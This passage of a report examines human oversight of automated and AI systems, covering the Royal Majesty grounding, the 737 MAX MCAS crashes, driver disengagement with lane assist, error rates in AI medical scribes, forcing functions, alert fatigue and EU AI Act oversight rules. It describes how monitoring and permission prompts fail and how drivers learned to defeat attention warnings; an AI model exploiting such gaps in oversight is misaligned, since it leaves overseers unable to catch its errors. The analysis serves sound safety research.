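The available experiments offer little evidence that social features help people notice errors. In the two 2026 experiments with Sawyer, 24 of 28 people noticed when the eyes were wrong, and 23 of 28 noticed when the arrows were wrong. There is somewhat more evidence that people's reactions don't match a robot's actual reliability, since they rated Tom as less reliable than an otherwise identical machine without eyes. A better test would have expressive and plain robots make the same errors, then count how many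 errors people caught and how many correct actions they wrongly doubted.

Such a test should also include a wider range of people. All of Topoglu's participants were young men, and women or older people might react differently. Many participants in the cobot experiments were students, often of psychology or human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Older people who live with care robots might be more forgiving of an interruption, or less able to tell it from a fault.

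The researchers staged the faults, and the robots usually performed perfectly before them, whereas a robot in a home might make small mistakes from the first day. The sessions also lasted between about 35 minutes and two and a half hours, so the robots were still fairly new to the participants. After a year, the owner of a home robot might have learned which of its peculiarities matter, as participants in the 2025 experiment seem to have got used to Sawyer's indirect movements in less than an hour. The owner might also have stopped noticing the peculiarities altogether.

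Ayaz and colleagues want to find out whether a robot can repair trust by admitting a mistake or apologising. Doing so would help oversight if the robot also identified what had gone wrong, for example by naming the pill box that needs recounting. If the apology restored the owner's trust but the fault remained, she might stop checking the robot's work.

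## Stepping in when AI is built into hospitals, vehicles and ships

When a robot hands someone the wrong part, they can refuse it. Stepping in is harder when the automation is one part of a larger job, such as steering a ship or writing up a medical consultation, because the person in charge may see no sign that anything needs correcting. Two older accidents are useful examples, although few people would call either system AI today, because investigators reconstructed in detail what the operators could see, what signalled the fault, who could override the automation and who else was watching.

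### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought the ship was in the shipping lane, about 17 miles from its actual position. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to the GPS antenna cable, whose connection separated about 52 minutes after the ship left port. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a known starting point, the ship's heading and its speed. The autopilot kept steering by these positions but no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship slowly westwards for the next 33 hours.

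The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, then showed the letters SOL and DR in very small characters for the rest of the voyage. But it stood in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The map on the console looked the same as it did when GPS was working.

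The officers relied on a different alarm, which compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded when they were more than 200 metres apart. When interference made the GPS reading jump, the two positions diverged and the alarm went off, so the crew had learned to treat it as their warning of bad GPS data. After the cable failed, the receiver was calculating its position from the same compass and speed log that the autopilot used. The two positions were therefore nearly equal, and the alarm stayed silent however far both were from the ship's true position.

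The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two receivers' positions. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero; otherwise, it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

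Several other people were watching. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lane. He couldn't confirm it by eye because of glare, and the target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The captain visited the bridge twice during this watch and found that the chart agreed with the radar map, but both used the same positions. People on a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship they had seen in an unusual place, but their call conveyed no urgency.

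At about 22:20 the ship veered one way and then sharply the other. The second officer immediately switched to manual steering, without knowing what was wrong. Any officer on watch could have done so at any time since the ship left Bermuda. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar, saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away and ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

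### Surprise and situation awareness

The ship's swerve, five minutes before the grounding, was an automation surprise because the second officer neither expected it nor could explain it. The officers had lost what psychologists call situation awareness long before then. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes three levels of it: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and thinking ahead. The officers did not perceive the letters DR. The second officer heard about the red lights but did not understand that they were on Nantucket, so he could not foresee the shoal.

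The NTSB partly blames passive monitoring. Automation had taken the officers "out of the control loop", leaving them to watch equipment that seldom failed. Gouraud and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study that supports this kind of explanation. Pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when the pilots did not need to interact with the system.

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers did carry out a check every hour, but it could not reveal the fault because the chart and the console drew on the same source. They needed to look at the second receiver or out of the window, because paying more attention to the console would not have helped.

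### A flight control that pilots did not know about

The pilots in the first Boeing 737 MAX accident had the opposite problem, because they received many warnings but had no way to tell what was causing them. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

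The Lion Air pilots' control column shook to warn of a stall, their instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes, and the trim wheels beside their knees turned as the stabiliser moved. None of these signs showed that MCAS was moving the stabiliser. An alert meant to warn them of a mismatch between the two angle sensors did not work on their aircraft because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display.

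The pilots experienced the automation surprise early and repeatedly. Pulling back on the column normally stopped automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had designed the system so that this safeguard didn't work while MCAS was active. The captain used a switch on the column to counter the nose-down trim more than 20 times, but MCAS could start again five seconds after each time he released the switch.

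The pilots also had a complete override, a pair of switches that cut the electric power to the stabiliser. After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded crews to use them, and the Ethiopian crew did. But by then their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Within minutes of take-off, the pilots probably no longer had an available action that would reduce the risk, which is Gaube and colleagues' second condition for a successful intervention.

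The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew did stop MCAS when the same aircraft developed the same fault on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew, who had a third pilot with them in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain logged the instrument disagreements but not the shaking control column or the use of the switches. Engineers worked on the faults he had listed, and the aircraft took off the next morning with a different crew, who had to work out the problem from the beginning.

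### A month with a car that helps to steer

In a partly automated car, the software keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from other traffic while the driver supervises. She can see the road and a symbol that shows whether the system is on, and she can override it by braking or turning the wheel. The car may sound a warning when it detects that it has reached a limit. If it fails to detect a stopped lorry, however, it gives no warning, and the driver has to notice the lorry herself.

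Drivers supervise such a car less as they get used to it. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo that could help with steering as well as speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. But another MIT study, which recorded Tesla drivers' eyes around the moments when they switched Autopilot off, also found that they looked at the road less with the system on than after they had taken over.

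Many cars monitor whether the driver is paying attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. When the car detected no slight movement of the steering wheel, it gave increasingly insistent warnings. The drivers received 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles and usually responded within seconds. Far fewer warnings escalated after the first week.

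In the video, drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and took their hands off the wheel around the time of the warnings. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the warnings and how small a nudge of the wheel would stop them. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded instead that its customers were becoming more careful. A nudge is less effective when a camera follows the driver's eyes, although someone can face the road without taking it in.

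### AI that writes the doctor's notes

An AI scribe is ambient AI that listens while a clinician talks to a patient and then drafts a note for the medical record. Before signing the note, the clinician can check it against her memory and correct or delete anything. However, errors are usually not marked, and she may have no recording to consult. The Swedish system described below stores no audio, to protect patients' privacy.

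These drafts contain errors fairly often, though most are minor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts from their own consultations. They found that 18% of the assessed drafts left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained something invented, and 9.3% misreported real information, for instance by attributing it to the wrong person. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

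A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), suggested milder problems. For two months, 238 physicians worked with one of two AI scribes or with none. Those with a scribe used it in about three visits out of ten and said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Physicians reported one mild adverse event. The trial asked them for their impressions and did not audit the notes, so it can't show how many errors they missed.

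*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared notes drafted by AI scribes with transcripts of the consultations. Three commercial scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each one. The panel confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes, often in information about allergies or medicines. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note still recorded one and described the patient's rash.

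No clinician had edited these drafts, and the scribes lacked the patient records they would have in some clinics. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the figure falls to 24.8%. Two clinicians checked samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with 32 out of 33. The rate also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues found failures in 28% to 97% of a sample of notes, depending on the standard they applied. But they found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis.

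Human-written notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes on the same consultations, though the vendor had an interest in the comparison.

### Do clinicians check less over time?

Human checking can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

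Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit the drafts. At Davis, the median note had 9% of its words changed, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes for which data were available unedited. If those notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 drafts would have kept one. The real number is probably lower, since a physician who reads a correct note has no reason to edit it.

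Much of the editing of AI draft notes has little to do with errors. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mostly compressed and reorganised wordy drafts, while a small group changed very little. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced passages, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. This may be a useful correction if the drafts sound too sure of a diagnosis, but it could also reflect professional habit.

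The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care has warned of automation bias among clinicians who use AI scribes, according to Medical Economics (2026). If clinicians became complacent as they gained experience, they might edit the notes less. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026), which has the largest dataset, found no such decline in notes by 1,295 clinicians at a health-care company in Sweden.

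| Measure | First two months | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Median editing time, edited notes | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Notes without recorded edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |

Some of the paper's authors work for the scribe's manufacturer, though an independent researcher did the statistics. The larger problem is that nobody knows whether clinicians accepted the unedited notes as they were, corrected them later in the records system or threw them away. The clinicians had also received about five hours of training, so any change in their habits may have come before the measurements began.

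Emergency clinicians in the United States also seem to have kept revising. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' AI-assisted notes with notes the same clinicians wrote conventionally. After the first draft, the clinicians spent about as long editing either kind, with a median difference of 10 seconds that could easily be due to chance. But clinicians already know what they put in their own drafts, so they may need to read an AI draft more closely, and equal editing time does not show that they did.

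None of these studies compared how many errors clinicians caught in their first month with how many they caught in their twelfth. A clinician could spend 84 seconds on every note for a year while gradually shifting from checking the medicines to improving the prose.

### What an institution can see

Patients may benefit from a good deal of supervision of an AI scribe even if they never see it at work. Sanmark and colleagues describe several layers of supervision in Sweden. The scribe is a class I medical device under EU law, so its manufacturer must assess and reduce its risks. Clinicians can't transfer a note to the record until a compulsory review period has passed. Managers can monitor how often staff edit and transfer notes, and monthly audits check for invented or missing information. England has had less supervision. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*,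 Stanciuc (2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use there and that none was regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England, a body that represents patients, nevertheless found that scribes had recorded the wrong drugs and diagnoses.

An institution can also detect faults more easily than even a careful individual, because it sees many more cases. Suppose an AI scribe records an examination that never happened in one note in 200. Of clinicians who each produce 100 notes, about 61% will never see the error, 30% will see it once and only 9% more than once. A clinician who sees it once will probably delete it as a one-off mistake. An auditor who reviews 10,000 notes should find about 50 examples, enough to recognise a fault in the product and complain to its maker.

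This is a serious objection to the idea that people oversee invisible systems badly. It suggests that a hospital should care more about whether anyone collects the scribe's errors than about how noticeable the scribe is. Institutions can also look for problems before expanding a system's use. The Davis physicians assessed their drafts during a pilot that the health system ran before introducing scribes more widely.

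Institutions often measure a proxy for what they care about. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that physicians leave unedited, as an early sign of falling vigilance. A rise could mean that physicians have stopped reading the notes, or that the AI scribe has improved. Auditing notes for errors is better, but only if the standard stays the same. When Fox and colleagues gave the same strict instruction to two AI reviewers, one found failures in 54.8% of sampled notes and the other in 27.8%. If a hospital switched from the first reviewer to the second, its reported error rate would fall by about half without any change in the notes.

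### Crash reports that exposed a fault

Institutional monitoring worked for Tesla's Autopilot, though slowly. A driver who hits a parked fire engine knows about only that crash, and may well blame herself. In August 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation after identifying 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles were attending to an earlier incident. It then reviewed 956 reported crashes. In 59 of the 109 with enough detail, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds.

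The regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled more than two million cars in the United States for a software update that added more alerts. Individual drivers could brake, but they could not have made this change themselves. The regulator kept monitoring the cars, found further crashes among those that had received the update, and opened a second investigation into whether the remedy was adequate.

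The investigation took more than two years to produce a recall, and it depended on crashes happening and people reporting them. Harm from bad clinical notes is harder to see, and when a clinician corrects one without reporting it, regulators have no record of the error.

### Records that did not prevent an accident

An automatic record helps people step in only if someone reads it in time. A logger on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge took its course and speed from the GPS. From the first afternoon, the recorded course alternated between 197 and 0 degrees at a constant 12.7 knots, while the ship was heading about 336 degrees. These entries were plainly wrong for a ship on a steady course, and the NTSB later used them to date the failure. There is no sign that anyone on board noticed them during the voyage.

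The 737 MAX had far more institutional oversight, but that oversight failed at several points. The FAA had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser about four times as far as in the original design. Key FAA officials did not know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. Certification therefore relied on an outdated description of the system, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s hourly fixes relied on the faulty receiver.

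In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had already sent airlines instructions on using the cutout switches, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Pilots were therefore the last defence, and they would have to recognise the fault in the first minutes of a flight while the control column shook. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the Ethiopian crew had tried to do this and failed.

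## Design and rules that make oversight easier

After the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both angle sensors, to act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never to push harder than a pilot could counter by pulling on the column. It also made the warning that the sensors disagree work on every aircraft, and pilots had to train for the fault in a simulator. These changes repaired different steps of oversight. Remedies for other automated systems also address particular steps, and each has a drawback.

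### Making a system noticeable

People often miss status lights, which are the simplest way to show that a system is working. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people noticed the small light that comes on when a laptop's camera is recording. Only 45% noticed it while working on the computer, and 5% while doing a task on paper in front of it. A new symbol on the screen raised these figures to 93% and 59%. However, the symbol is also distracting, and the distraction would be much greater in a house where forty devices each had one.

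An activity log helps people who were not watching. One Nest owner learned from his log how long his air conditioning ran each day. But somebody has to open the log, and if the system writes its own, the log can repeat the system's errors. One such log listed garlic puffs that were not in the cart. A separate source, such as an electricity meter that shows whether the heating ran, is a better check.

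Lights and logs don't reliably show when a system has stopped receiving data. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver chirped once when it lost its signal, and the crew took the silence that followed to mean it was working. A monitoring service can avoid this problem by having every sensor report at fixed intervals and treating a missing report as an alarm. It would then find a dead battery within hours, but it would also get a false alarm whenever a resident's internet connection failed.

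### Matching a system's manner to its ability

If a humanlike manner makes people trust machines too much, designers could remove it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) mentions Wagner and colleagues' recommendation to avoid features that encourage people to see robots as human. Avoiding such features would probably prevent few errors, since people in Holbrook's drone task followed a text box almost as often as an animated humanoid. Removing a reminder robot's face could also make it less pleasant for an older person who lives alone.

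Making a system hesitate when it is more likely to be wrong is probably more useful. People relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". To use such phrases honestly, a manufacturer would have to measure how often the system is right after each one, and measure again whenever it changed the model.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist, that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think. Buçinca and her colleagues tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and then chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it,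 or click a button to get it.

The table gives the results for the ingredient to remove.

| Measure | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing steps helped people resist bad advice, although people without any AI still did much better on the pictures the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so the averages imply that accuracy on the pictures it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. A forcing step is therefore most useful where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

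The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that asking people for a judgement first works better than making them wait. Participants found the systems with forcing steps more complex. When the advice was wrong, they also tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the safer designs.

The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, though that increase could be due to chance.

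### Keeping people in practice

People also monitor automation better after doing its job for a while. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used the three-task flight simulation described earlier. Halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions, some participants took over the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes. Until then, every group had been missing many failures. Afterwards, the participants who had taken over caught significantly more than those whose automation had run without a break.

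Doing a task by hand for ten minutes out of 90 is a small burden in a simulator, but a larger one in a hospital that bought an AI scribe to save its doctors from writing notes. The method also works only if people can still do the task safely without the AI.

Varying the workload may also help, because people monitor badly both when they are busy with other tasks and when they have watched a dull display for too long. An employer could alternate short periods of pure monitoring with other work, although the flight experiments did not test this.

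Another remedy is to plant errors, because people overlook what they seldom find. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airport X-ray machines can insert the image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, then tell the screener that it was a test.

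Planted errors also let an organization estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, which ordinary records cannot show. For example, if a hospital plants 50 errors in an AI scribe's drafts and its doctors catch 30, it can estimate that they catch 60% of errors of that kind. It could repeat the test after a year to see whether they had become less careful. The hospital would have to remove every planted error before it reached a patient's record, and people who expect tests may raise more false alarms.

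### Stopping and undoing

An override is useful only if the person who needs it can reach it. Someone lying on the floor in front of a robot can't reach a button on its back, and a tenant can't change a setting in an app if only the landlord has the password. Even when a control is within reach, people can use it too late for it to help, as the Ethiopian Airlines crew did with the 737 MAX's cutout switches.

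People have longer to catch a mistake if an action is reversible. If an AI agent moves files into a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, weekly checks by an overseer can be enough. The Swedish scribe's compulsory review period has a similar effect. These measures require storage and cause delays, and some actions cannot be undone, such as giving a patient the wrong pill. The best evidence about stop controls comes from accidents like these, which show how an override can fail but not how much a better one would help.

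### When more visibility makes oversight worse

In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety warnings. Overriding them is often right, because many are irrelevant to the patient, but people who dismiss warnings all day may also dismiss one that matters, a problem known as alert fatigue.

A more sensitive alarm can let more errors through if it produces more alerts than a reviewer can examine. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to examine 60 alerts. One alarm flags nine of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. That makes about 59 alerts, so she can examine them all and find nine errors. A more sensitive alarm flags all 10 wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones, which makes 208 alerts. If she examines 60 of them at random, she will find about three errors.

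Permission prompts have a similar problem. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when prompted. Asking only about actions with serious consequences would make people more likely to read each prompt. But then someone has to decide which actions those are, and Anthropic uses another automated check for most of those decisions.

People also tend to ignore notices that appear everywhere. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) warn of this "banner blindness" and recommend adjusting notices to the context. They consider one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases.

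### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these remedies. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

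Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone is a weak remedy. It comes from training, and Buçinca and her colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did. A provider could comply more convincingly by building in a forcing step, but Article 14 does not require one.

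The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each of them independently spots 60% of false matches, together they will stop 84%, but only 60% if one copies the other.

None of Article 14 applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The table follows the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

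| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of listed high-risk uses (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |

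Generative systems on sale before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The delay to Article 14 could last longer for some products, because a company that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

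Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's guidelines, neither a general line such as "Services on this website use AI" nor a sentence in the terms and conditions is enough. An AI agent that contacts other people must also disclose whom it is acting for. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will use them.

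One stated aim of Article 50 is to prevent overreliance. The notice can make people aware that an AI system is present, but it does little to help them see what state the system is in or check its output. Holbrook's participants knew that their adviser was a machine, and they still gave way to its random advice.

### Whether the law reaches ambient systems

Article 50's main duty covers only systems that interact directly with people, which the Commission interprets as a two-way exchange. It does not cover systems that only collect data, or recommender systems such as Facebook's news feed. The duty also does not apply when it is obvious that the other party is AI. The guidelines give the example of ambient AI that only helps to run a home appliance.

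The next table applies these rules to several systems. Its last column is partly inference, because the oversight duty depends on each product's details.

| System | Must people be told about the AI? | Will Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a shop's website | Yes | Probably not |
| Learning thermostat | No | Probably not |
| News feed | Not under Article 50 | Probably not |
| AI scribe sold as a class I medical device | Probably not the patient | Probably not |
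| Shop camera that sorts visitors by age | Yes | Only if high-risk |

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require online platforms to explain the main criteria by which they rank posts. The scribe's omission is surprising, but an AI medical device counts as high-risk only if its product rules require an outside body to assess it, and manufacturers of class I devices can usually certify themselves. The thermostat is not high-risk partly because the Digital Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude functions meant only for convenience, automation or user assistance. A component can still qualify if its failure endangers people, as a heating failure might in a frail person's home.

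The law can apply even to a system that never addresses anyone, such as a camera. Businesses that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform everyone exposed to it, including children, for instance by posting a notice at each entrance. But this duty does not apply to private individuals at home, so the owner of a doorbell that recognises faces need not tell visitors.

AI in a thermostat does not seem obvious. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and warns that knowing AI exists is different from recognising it. The pregnant daughter in California probably had no idea that her father's thermostat would base a rule on her visit. There is still a good argument for the exception, since people would soon stop noticing notices if every appliance had one. A small mark on the dial that appeared only while the thermostat was learning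 would be more informative to a guest than a label that said "AI".

### Rules for humanlike AI

Lawmakers have been much more active on AI that acts like a person. China's interim measures on such AI took effect on 15 July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). They apply to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). They might well apply to the humanoid that UBTECH advertises as a companion for older people.

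Just Security explains that providers must tell users they are talking to AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers may not cater to users so much that users become emotionally dependent, or manipulate them into decisions against their own interests. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

American states have passed narrower laws on companion chatbots. California's took effect in January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's will on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) notes that Washington's law covers systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship", but not those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

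MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* compares how often chatbots must remind people that they are talking to an AI. New York and Colorado, among others, require a reminder every three hours for everyone. California and Oregon require this only for minors. Washington will require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. More frequent reminders may protect children better, or children may learn to click them away.

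These laws cover systems with a friendly manner, whether or not their advice is correct, and mostly address emotional dependence. A neutral assistant that gives wrong advice about medicines could fall outside them. The laws therefore do little to help people check what a chatbot tells them.

### Safety standards for humanoid robots

A safe stop button is harder to design for a humanoid robot than for a wheeled one. Cutting the power brings most wheeled robots to a safe halt, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and may fall on the person who pressed the button. It needs a controlled stop, such as sitting down before the power is cut, which takes time and working software.

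*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social questions. In 2025 a working group of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must actively keep their balance, but the draft covers industrial robots, not household ones.

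EU law on these robots is also changing. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including human oversight, to the EU's machinery rules. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The law is less clear on whether people must be told that a humanoid robot is AI. The Commission's guidelines apply Article 50's disclosure rule to humanoid robots unless they are obviously artificial, and visible mechanical parts help make that obvious. But only a few articles of the amended Act apply to AI that counts as high-risk machinery, and on a literal reading Article 50 is not one of them.

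### Whether an overseer makes a bad system look good

Critics of these rules argue that a human overseer can make people trust a system more than they should. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines two hospitals that plan treatments with the same tool, "DocBot". One automates the plans fully, while the other has doctors review them. Patients will probably prefer the second, and In-Mind cites strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved. But if the doctors approve everything, or have no authority to change a plan, the patients are no safer. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says that too many people treat oversight as a panacea.

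The overseer may even make decisions worse. If DocBot is right in 90% of cases and the doctors overseeing it are right in 80%, the doctors will sometimes replace a good plan with a bad one. In-Mind reports that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate overall, though the evidence varies by task.

In-Mind recommends designing oversight properly instead of giving it up. A hospital should first decide what the doctor is there to do, such as catch errors, explain a plan to the patient, or hear objections to it. It should then give her the training, authority and time to do that job, and not expect her to catch every risk that the other safeguards miss. This is a good approach only if the hospital also measures the results.

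Suppose DocBot produces 1,000 plans, 100 of them wrong, and doctors correct 40 of the wrong ones. If they also make 50 correct plans wrong, accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. If they make only 10 correct plans wrong, it rises to 93%. A hospital that counted only the corrections could not tell whether the doctors had raised or lowered accuracy.
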